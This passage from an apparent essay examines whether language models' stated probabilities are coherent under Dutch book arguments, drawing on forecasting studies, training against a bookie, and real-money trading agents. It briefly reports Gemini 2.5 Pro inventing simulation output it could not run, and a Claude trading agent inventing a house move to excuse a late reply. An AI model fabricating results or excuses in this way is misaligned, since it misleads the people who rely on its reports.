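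| Questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | First answer | Second answer | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election / someone else wins | 50% | 55% | 0.025 |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by September 2026 / it does not | 35% | 88% | 0.115 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass in October 2026 / at least 75% | 60% | 80% | 0.10 |
| An India–Pakistan conflict causes at least 1,000 deaths / a four-figure death toll | 3% | 10% | 0.035 |

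The profits in the last column follow from the models' answers. The study recorded only whether a violation occurred, so a gap of one percentage point counted as much as a gap of 20. Six nested events form 15 pairs, any of which can be in the wrong order. Because the models sampled their answers, even two sessions with identical questions might have produced different answers.

A few of the rewordings also changed the meaning. One question asked whether courts would "block" certain restrictions on postal ballots, and its rewording asked whether they would "strike down" those restrictions. Qwen answered 70% and 60%, which is coherent if a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Gemini's answers of 30% and 35% are incoherent on either reading.

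When the researchers asked the related questions one after another in the same session, violations fell to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini and to one of the 30 for Gemma. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one session to the next.

This is plausible, but a model can also become consistent within a session by adjusting later answers to fit the first. Suppose Gemini had started with the Democrats at 50% and subtracted that from 100% to get 50% for everyone else. In a session with the questions reversed, it might have started with 55% for everyone else and subtracted to get 45% for the Democrats. The prices in each session would be coherent, but a bookie who dealt with both could buy a ticket on the Democrats for 0.45 in one and sell it for 0.50 in the other. Asking the questions together therefore protects against Dutch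 books within a session, but the model may still give different coherent prices in different sessions.

### Revising probabilities on evidence

The same study tested whether models conditionalize. In one task, the researchers invented a set of proteins, told the model how likely each was to produce various measurements, and asked it to identify an unknown protein from a series of results. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each protein after a new measurement should be proportional to its earlier probability times the likelihood that it would produce that measurement.

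In one case with four equally likely proteins, the measurement was about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. The correct probabilities were therefore 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Gemma answered 0.643 and 0.357 with its reasoning mode off, and gave exactly the correct probabilities with it on.

This result was typical of the larger experiment. Without reasoning, stronger models often identified the most likely protein but assigned it too much or too little probability, while weaker ones did no better than chance. By the end of a series of measurements, every model assigned the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent would. With reasoning, recent models came close to the correct probabilities on this task. Gemma also stayed mostly consistent over ten answers in a game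 of Twenty Questions, where the researchers compared its conclusions with its own estimates of how well each animal fit each answer.

A harder version of the protein task needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this but could not run code, so it made up the simulation's output. In one case it gave a probability of 0.85 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.26. When the researchers let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.27.

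These tests supplied all the evidence and the starting probabilities in one session, where models are also most coherent. They don't test whether the price a model quotes for a conditional bet would match its price in a new session after the evidence comes in. A Lewis–Teller book exploits a mismatch between those two prices.

### Stated probabilities and actual bets

In the stock and world-events experiments, the researchers asked the models for probabilities and calculated what a bookie could have won if the models had been willing to trade at them. They didn't offer the models any bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* therefore treats the profit as a measure of incoherence, not a return that anyone could earn, and leaves open whether a model's answers correspond to beliefs.

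Some evidence suggests that models wouldn't trade at the probabilities they state. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) gave models a simulated prediction market and found that they often bet against their own confident predictions. Stronger and better-calibrated models were sometimes less consistent in this respect than smaller ones. Andrews also describes work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities models state don't fully explain their choices.

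A Dutch book built from stated probabilities may therefore fail. A model that states 0.60 for rain and 0.50 for a dry day might refuse to buy one of the tickets. But its bets could be exploitable even when its stated probabilities are coherent. People may also use its stated probabilities to make decisions, whether or not the model would act on them.

### Moving prices to the nearest coherent set

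The simplest way to reduce incoherence is to correct a model's answers without changing the model. If a model prices rain at 0.60 and a dry day at 0.50, its owner can lower each price by 0.05. The new prices, 0.55 and 0.45, are coherent and have a lower total squared error whether or not it rains. The total falls from 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 to 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it stays dry.

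This always works. Dragonevskiy proves a version of the result and credits the core of it to a 2009 paper by Predd and colleagues. Write q for the list of the model's prices, r for the nearest coherent list, and w for the outcome, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't. The squared distance between two lists, written |q − r|², is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, and r is the coherent list that makes it as small as possible. The squared error of the original prices can be divided into three parts:

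|q − w|² = |q − r|² + |r − w|² + 2(q − r)·(r − w),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the last part is never negative, the repaired prices r have a smaller squared error than q in every outcome, by at least |q − r|².

To see why it can't be negative, take prices that lie a small fraction t of the way from r to w. These are coherent too, because w is what someone certain of the outcome would quote, and any mixture of two coherent lists is coherent. Their squared distance from q is

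|q − r|² + 2t(q − r)·(r − w) + t²|r − w|².

(q − r)·(r − w) cannot be negative. If it were, the middle term would outweigh the last one for small enough t, and the new prices would be closer to q than r is, even though r is the closest coherent list.

The argument also works if the owner enforces only some of the relations among the prices, as long as the set of permitted prices is convex and includes every possible outcome. So an owner who can't list all the atoms can still enforce the relations that are easy to check, without making the total score worse.

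Other ways of making prices coherent don't have this guarantee. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) starts from the observation that when models know little about a subject, they tend to be confident in any claim they are shown about it. Its method has a model propose rival answers to a question, gets a separate confidence for each, and divides the original confidence by the total. Suppose exactly one of three answers is right, and the model gives them confidences of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30.

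| Prices | Squared error if the first is right | If the second is right | If the third is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.80, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.380 | 0.980 | 1.380 |
| Divided by their total: 0.50, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.383 | 0.758 | 1.008 |
| Nearest coherent: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.260 | 0.860 | 1.260 |

Moving to the nearest coherent prices reduces the squared error by 0.12 in every case. Dividing each price by the total reduces it by much more if the answer the model priced highest is wrong, but slightly increases it if that answer is right. Division may well be the better repair for a model that is usually overconfident, but knowing that requires evidence about the model's accuracy.

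The guaranteed improvement is often tiny. In the earlier stock example, where GPT-OSS-120B's three prices each had to move by 0.0111, the total squared error falls by only about 0.0004. For Mistral Small 3.2, the total across the 14 prices would fall by at least 0.04 on average, or about 0.003 per price. The guarantee covers only the total, so an individual price can become less accurate. If it rains in London, the repaired price for rain, 0.55, is worse than the original 0.60, and the improvement comes from the price for a dry day.

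A lower squared error also does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.60 in one wording and 0.30 in another. The repair sets both to 0.45, which reduces the squared error but puts both answers below one half, so both are now wrong instead of one. Dragonevskiy saw something like this when he applied the repair to an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of differently worded questions.

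The owner needs all the related prices before correcting any of them, but a chatbot's users ask their questions separately. Paleka and colleagues address this by having the forecasting system generate a related question each time. Before answering about an event, the system also forecasts the negation and adjusts the two forecasts to agree. With GPT-4o-mini, one round of this reduced the share of failed negation checks from 43% to 33%, and four rounds reduced it to 9%. One round isn't enough, presumably because when the system is asked about the negation, it writes a new question negating that one, which may get a different answer from the original. The share of failed checks on reworded questions, which the method didn't target, rose from 27% to 36% after one round, then fell to 17% after four.

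Another simple repair is to ask the same question several times and average the answers. The bookie's guaranteed profit against the averaged prices can't exceed the average of its guaranteed profits against the separate sets of prices. The two are equal if the stakes are fixed, but against separate sets the bookie can choose different stakes for each. Averaging did little for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers hardly varied between passes.

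### Training a model against a bookie

Developers can also try to remove incoherence through training. Training for accuracy alone may remove some of it, as the squared-error example in the previous section suggested. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for forecasting real events well, its violations on the checks of Paleka and colleagues also became less serious.

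Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. A program would invent events with known logical relations, ask the model for prices, solve the linear program, and penalize the model in proportion to the profit. This would not require correct answers. The program could also ask about the same event in several wordings and count any disagreement, and a second model could search for questions likely to expose a Dutch book. Andrews presents this as a supplement to other training.

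Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple facts and added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bookie could guarantee with two bets, placed either on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats. Compared with runs trained on the facts alone, the median profit from negations fell from 0.331 to 0.003, and the average profit across formats fell from 0.094 to 0.043.

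However, two of the four runs became coherent but inaccurate. Dragonevskiy found that a model could collapse in two ways. It could price everything at 0.50, so that the prices of a claim and its negation always added up to 1 and every format gave the same price, or it could give extreme prices that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. In both cases the bookie earns nothing and the penalty disappears. The collapsed runs did no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons together, while the best run got 97.5% of them right.

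The theorem about squared error does not rule this out. It shows that a model can become more coherent and more accurate at once, but it applies only to a move to the nearest coherent prices. A penalty on profit is satisfied equally by any coherent prices, including ones far from where the model started.

Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty, for squared error on any claim in the books that was known to be true or false. He also ran versions without the bookie to find out which penalty caused the improvement.

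| Training | Median profit from a claim and its negation | Average profit from two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and squared-error penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, squared-error penalty and bookie | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The squared-error penalty helped with negations, because it pushed a claim and its negation towards opposite values. Only the bookie reduced disagreement between formats. With both penalties, eight of ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for training on facts alone. The table also suggests that training on facts alone can make a model slightly less coherent. Dragonevskiy found the same for claims such as "A is older than B, and B is older than C, so A is older than C", which the bookie never bet on. The average profit on these claims rose from 0.004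 to 0.020 with training on facts alone, and fell to 0.0015 with the bookie.

In these runs, a formula gave the bookie its best bets. A bookie dealing with ordinary text would have to find them, so Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to do this. The network could divide its stake among four real books and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim, without labels showing which were which. It learned to put about 75% of its stake on the real books, up from about half at the start. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as with the bookie that used the formula, though its results on chained comparisons were worse and more variable.

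The method was less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model. Profit from negations fell to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed. Four later runs with different penalty weights didn't collapse, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved. Results were better on Microsoft's Phi-3.5, where the average profit from negations fell from 0.221 to 0.076 and accuracy was higher than with training on facts alone. The improvement also mostly carried over to a phrasing of negation that hadn't appeared in training, where the median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 without the bookie.

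All of these results come from small models and questions built from templates. The prices were token probabilities for "yes" and "true", so it is not yet known whether the same training would make the numbers a model writes in its answers more coherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* suggests training models to reason about related events before they answer, since GPT-OSS-120B was already nearly coherent when it saw all 14 questions together. A model trained this way might work out the other 13 prices when a user asks for only one.

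## Whether the argument applies to agents that act through text

The guaranteed profits reported so far were hypothetical, because nobody bet against the models. Before a Dutch book can count against a language model, we need to know whether text can be a bet and, if so, whose bet it is.

### When text counts as a bet

Goldstein accepts that a language model's actions consist of text, but he thinks they are still actions. Models already play social deduction games, in which players talk and lie to one another, and they use text to operate other software. People bet with words too. A woman who phones her bookmaker and says "ten pounds on the grey horse" has placed a bet. If she says the same thing to a friend while they watch the race on television, she hasn't placed a bet unless the friend accepts it.

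The caller's words are a bet rather than just an opinion about a horse because of what other people do with them. The bookmaker accepts the bet and, after the race, settles it by checking the result and moving the money. The caller also has an account that will lose ten pounds if the horse loses.

A language model's text can meet these conditions fully, partly or not at all.

| Text | Who accepts it? | Who settles it? | Who can lose? |
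|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast: "60%" | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless someone acts on it |
| An answer to the Casino prompt: "30 dollars" | The tester, within the game | The tester, if anyone keeps score | Nobody outside the game |
| A tool call that places an order | Another trader, through an exchange | The exchange | The owner of the account |

The Casino prompt gives the model 1,000 dollars, but this is only a number in the text. The prompt asks only for the price at which the model would be indifferent between buying and selling, so the model hasn't bought or sold anything until someone chooses a side. Goldstein infers from the model's prices that it will agree to three losing bets. He also considers that an agent might not care about winning money in the Casino. If so, its answers would be weak evidence of what it believes.

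A *tool call* is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out, such as an order to buy 100 contracts on rain at 0.60. The model produces it token by token, like any other text, but the agent pays for the contracts once the exchange matches the order with another trader.

On the practical reading of the Dutch book argument, only orders like this can cost anyone money directly. If a Dutch book is instead read as a sign of inconsistency, the argument may also apply to a forecast or a Casino answer, as long as it reflects how the model evaluates bets.

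### Models that trade with real money

Traders on prediction markets buy and sell unit bets, which are contracts that pay 1 dollar if an event occurs. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on six models that traded on the Kalshi exchange, each with 10,000 dollars of real money. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, software gave each model the current prices and its own positions every 15 to 45 minutes, and carried out the orders it wrote. The models could search the web and keep notes, and no human overruled their trades. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting money.

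The model's orders became bets only if someone accepted them, and the exchange often rejected them because nobody would trade at the model's price. When four newer models traded with simulated money for three days, their orders always went through because no real trader was needed on the other side.

An agent trading on Kalshi can also make the London agent's loss in a real account. To leave a position, an agent buys the opposite side, and the exchange pays 1 dollar for each matched pair. An agent that paid 0.60 for "rain" and 0.50 for "no rain" gets back 1 dollar after spending 1.10. But this doesn't prove that its prices were incoherent. It may have bought "rain" at 0.60, seen a better weather forecast, and bought "no rain" to limit its loss after the market price of rain had fallen to 0.50. To find a Dutch book, one would need to know the prices the agent would have accepted at the same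 moment.

The models' total losses don't show incoherence either. A coherent trader can also lose money through bad forecasts and through the gap between buying and selling prices, which Zhang and colleagues put at 2 to 5 cents in many of these markets.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) is the operators' report on a larger trial, run in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with their own money, and a separate agent traded each account for 21 days in a market of 12 cryptocurrencies. Every agent ran the same model, Qwen3-235B. The report found no sign that the agents could predict which way prices would move.

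Models have also sold things for people. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had them trade the belongings of 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated in the company's chat software without going back to the employees for approval, and struck 186 deals worth a total of just over 4,000 dollars.

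Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In that version, an agent offered 3 dollars for 19 ping-pong balls, and their owner later brought them to the office. In the other three, agents made offers and closed deals in the same way, but nobody had to hand anything over. The honoured deals were binding because Anthropic had promised the employees that they would be. The company says that policy and legal frameworks for models that make deals on people's behalf don't yet exist.

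### Whether choices match stated probabilities

Even a binding bet reveals an agent's credence only if the agent bets as its credences imply. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, looks for proof that this link between credences and choices is missing. It gives conditions under which the probabilities a model reports can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent, and applies them to medical diagnosis.

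In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out two tests of this kind that don't assume anything about the model's preferences. They gave models information about a patient and asked in one session how likely the patient was to have a condition. In another session, the models had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

The first test is whether the stated probability reflects all the information about the patient that affects the model's choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of being ill but diagnoses only 40 of them. If 0.30 reflects all the information behind those choices, the 40 should be no more likely to be ill than the other 60. If 18 of the 40 turn out to be ill but only 12 of the other 60, the model's choices contained information that its stated probabilities left out.

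All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but often by a small margin. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, predictions of who was ill had about 15% less error on average when they used the model's choice as well as its stated probability. The reduction was only 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and some of that may be noise.

The second test is whether a model's choices shift towards treating the patient as ill when its stated probability of illness rises. The choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in one, where Llama was judging children with a fever. The other six were consistent with the requirement but didn't show a clear shift at every step.

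Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent. If half the patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a probability of 0.40 and non-smokers 0.20, it should give 0.30 to a patient whose smoking status isn't given. The models' answers often broke this rule by a wide margin, and models that did well on the tests of choice didn't always do well on this one. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even if they are incoherent, and a bookie can easily exploit such a model.

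Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied the link between probabilities and choices. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They tested whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

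For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. For the best models, one stated probability was over 90% as informative for making these predictions as all the other answers combined. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

Some of the questions present the same decision in three ways. The model may be told to act if the probability is above one third, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains 2 points if the event occurs and loses 1 if it doesn't. At a probability of p, the bet's expected gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so it is worth taking when p is above one third, the same threshold as in the other two versions.

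Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet than to act in the other versions. Such a model might state 0.40 and still refuse the bet, even though its expected gain is 0.20 points. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could make this reasonable. This reluctance would also mean that the model buys only at lower prices than its stated probabilities suggest, so some Dutch books calculated from those probabilities would fail. The strongest models showed little of it.

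These results support the Dutch book argument's first premise, that an agent's credences fix its betting prices, at least roughly and for strong models. They don't show that the credences are coherent, because each case concerned a single yes-or-no event. A model could answer all 16 questions about A consistently, do the same for B and for "A or B", and still have three prices that are jointly incoherent.

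Results from other studies differ on how well models' choices match their stated probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about taking on contracts were approximately rational given the models' own reported chances of success. But in the simulated prediction market described earlier, models often bet against their own confident predictions.

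*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports an even weaker link in a board game with hidden information. Of 91 captures for which one system had named at least two squares as likely targets, only 24 (26%) were on a square it had named, compared with about 29% expected by chance. The paper notes that the system listed only its leading candidates, so it may have considered other squares without naming them.

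### Three candidates for the agent

The bets in these examples could belong to the trained model, to a single session, or to the deployed system, which combines a model with software, memory and money. To be the victim of a Dutch book in the full sense, an agent would need to have betting prices, have access to its earlier bets, and bear the loss.

| Candidate | Does it have prices? | Can it see earlier bets? | Does it bear the loss? |
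|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, across all sessions | Yes with greedy selection; with sampling, a range of them | No | No |
| Single session | For the bets that come up in it | Only those in its own text | No, except in a game |
| Deployed system with memory and funds | Yes, those at which it places orders | Yes, if its records include them | Its account shrinks, but the money is its owner's |

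With greedy selection, the trained model has a price for every bet that anyone might describe to it, so researchers can test those prices for coherence. But it has no money, and a lost bet doesn't change it unless its developers use the result in training. Nothing automatically combines its separate answers, either.

The 3,505 cryptocurrency accounts illustrate the difficulty. If one user's agent buys a coin for 60 cents while another's sells the same coin for 50, a trader who deals with both gains 10 cents. The same trained model produced both orders, but the combined loss of 10 cents is split between two users with separate accounts. Neither user is certain to have lost money, since the first may later sell the coin for more and the second may have bought it for less.

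Within a single session, an agent can see the bets already in its text, so it can notice that a new one would lock in a loss. But it usually has no money of its own, and the session may end before the bets are settled. For example, the agent might buy a ticket that pays out if it rains tomorrow, and the user might close the window tonight.

The deployed system comes closest on all three counts. In *Prediction Arena*, each round of trading started with a record of the agent's cash, positions and recent results. The software rejected orders the agent couldn't afford and let it put at most 15% of its account into any one market. An agent that lost money therefore had less to bet with later, even though the trained model hadn't changed.

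If the agent is the whole system, its betting prices may differ from the model's stated probabilities. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that traded on a live account at Polymarket, another prediction market. The paper treats the step from belief to trade as a separate layer and tests that layer with the forecasts held fixed. If that layer corrected incoherent forecasts before trading, the system could be safe from a bookie even though the model alone was not.

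Even then, the agent is trading with someone else's money. In Anthropic's experiment, each employee started with 100 dollars and received what was left after their agent's purchases and sales. A smaller Claude model sold one employee's broken bicycle for 38 dollars, and a larger model sold it to the same buyer for 65 dollars in another version of the market. If Anthropic had honoured the cheaper deal, the employee, not the model, would have been 27 dollars worse off. Someone whose own credences are coherent can thus lose to a bookie by letting an incoherent agent trade for them.

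### One model or many agents

Goldstein distinguishes the *agent of the model*, a single agent whose beliefs and desires would underlie everything the trained model writes, from the *agent of the context*, which would exist only within one conversation. His incoherence results are mainly a problem for the agent of the model, because a strong enough model can keep its answers consistent within a conversation.

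On this view, one trained model can give rise to many agents. Each agent's opinions may depend on how its conversation began, and the agent ceases to exist when the conversation ends. Goldstein suggests that people could use repeated trades to drain a hostile AI system's resources, though he acknowledges that this may fail within a session, where the system can see its earlier choices.

If each session is a separate agent, a Dutch book across sessions seems to show no more than a Dutch book against two people who disagree, as in Christensen's comparison. But two sessions with the same model and background information have the same evidence about the weather, while Anna and Ben may not. If the sessions' answers about the rain conflict only because one was asked about a wet day and the other about a dry one, the natural comparison is with one person whose answer depends on how the question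 is worded.

Sessions can also diverge because the model reasons differently in each. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each setting, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Yet answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict the model's choices after another. The model seemed to hold many, but not all, of the same beliefs across sessions.

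Different answers from separate sessions of the same model could be seen as disagreement between two agents or as inconsistency in one. Two doctors who read the same file may reach different conclusions without either being irrational, but a doctor who gives different opinions on the same file in the morning and the afternoon is unreliable. A hospital that uses a single model for all its patients has good reason to see differing answers as inconsistency in one agent, because it relies on the answers together. Someone who has one conversation with a chatbot has less reason to care what another session would have said.

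Goldstein asks whether coherence within a conversation would be enough for rationality in a person. He imagines someone whose inclinations to bet are incoherent but who bets coherently whenever they remember their earlier bets. He compares this person to a resolute chooser. They might form coherent beliefs by making their first few choices. Or their beliefs might be incoherent all along, with their earlier choices preventing some of those beliefs from affecting what they do. He leaves the question open.

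Under the first interpretation, a session's beliefs depend heavily on the order of the questions. A different first question could leave the session with a different set of coherent prices, as with Gemini's forecasts for the Democrats. So it is hard to see the first question as revealing a belief the session already had.

### Coherent beliefs behind incoherent answers

A model might still have coherent beliefs that its answers fail to express. Goldstein calls this "the ghost in the machine". He imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its token probabilities. The person's beliefs may be coherent, but their friends outside see only the bets the system accepts, and a bookie can exploit those bets.

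As Goldstein describes it, a proposal by Hofweber and colleagues (2024) finds such beliefs in the token probabilities themselves. They ask a model whether A is true, add up the token probabilities of all the affirmative answers, such as "yes" and "sure", and divide by the total for affirmative and negative answers. If the affirmative answers total 0.32, the negative ones 0.48, and irrelevant ones 0.20, the model's credence in A is 0.32/0.80 = 0.40. In the earlier yes-or-no example, this method gives coherent credences even though the model's answers contradict one another.

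Other researchers study the lists of numbers computed inside the network as it processes a sentence. They train a separate program, called a classifier, to turn these numbers into a probability that the sentence is true. This probability can differ from the model's text output, so some researchers hope to use the method to detect lies.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what such an internal state must be like to resemble a belief. They want it to be at least roughly coherent, because it is supposed to help explain why the model succeeds. It should also stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, since a belief is about the world, not the wording. But they regard coherence alone as too weak a test. For example, a classifier that assigned 0.50 to every claim and its negation would pass any check on negations without detecting anything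 the model believes. They therefore also require the state to guide the model's actions.

Goldstein argues that the proposed internal states fail this last requirement. A belief normally guides action together with a desire. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely takes an umbrella if they mind getting wet, and may leave it at home if they don't. He says that a language model selects its output according to its probability, and that desire plays no part.

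He adds that token probabilities can't stand in for the values of actions, because the two combine differently. Suppose A and B can't both happen. A has a probability of 0.4 and is worth 10 to an agent, and B has a probability of 0.2 and is worth 40. The probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities, 0.6, but its expected value is the average of the two values weighted by their probabilities, (0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 40)/0.6 = 20.

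Goldstein concedes that a network could in principle contain credences and desires that together control its token probabilities. His second argument is that its outputs would still be incoherent, whereas many theories of belief require the actions that beliefs cause to be at least fairly coherent.

The first argument seems hasty because it describes only the last step, in which the system selects a token. By then the network has already processed the whole prompt, including any goals the prompt gives it. Smolin and Wilder varied how bad it was to miss a case, from twice to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which should lower the probability needed to act from 33% to 5%. The strongest model came closest to adjusting its decisions as instructed. This is what one would expect if it combined something like a belief with something like a preference, even if the preference came from the prompt.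 They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the model believes anything.

The second argument depends on the claim that incoherent outputs are unavoidable, which is doubtful for systems that average their answers or reason before giving them. People also have beliefs despite breaking the rules of probability. Goldstein accepts this, but thinks human lapses are different because we can explain them as noise or particular biases that disturb a general tendency to act sensibly. He thinks a model's token probabilities explain its outputs better than beliefs and desires could. But both kinds of explanation can be true. A full account of someone's brain might predict their choices better than their beliefs do, without showing that they have no beliefs.

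He also suggests comparing how often models and people behave incoherently, since matching the human rate might be enough for a model to count as having beliefs. On this approach, how much incoherence there is matters more than whether there is any, which seems right.

Coherent credences wouldn't protect a system from losing money if it quoted incoherent prices, because the bookie trades at the quoted prices. But the fault would then lie in how the system turns its credences into prices, not in the credences themselves. This is the reverse of Pettigrew's example, in which a man has incoherent credences but coherent prices.

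### Role-play

Goldstein reports that Shanahan and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model such as ChatGPT doesn't have one fixed psychology. They see it as a role-playing device that takes on different characters in different contexts. A betting price would then belong to the character, not to the model. A novelist can write an optimist who expects sunshine and a pessimist who expects rain without being inconsistent, and the same would apply to a model that played both in separate sessions.

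This explanation of disagreements between sessions fits Dragonevskiy's two-author example, where the style of the question affects which author the model imitates. It fits the stock experiment in *Dutch Books for Language Models* less well, because every session started with the same instruction describing the model as a forecaster. If the sessions still gave incompatible answers, the model was either playing different forecasters or playing one forecaster inconsistently.

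Role-play also leaves it unclear who is responsible for a bet. In Anthropic's experiment, one employee's agent said it had replied late because it was busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The move was invented, but the agent was arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and the two employees and the dog did meet as planned.

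An actor who phones a real bookmaker in character and gives a real account number has placed a bet. Even if only the character believes the horse will win, the money comes out of that account if the horse loses.
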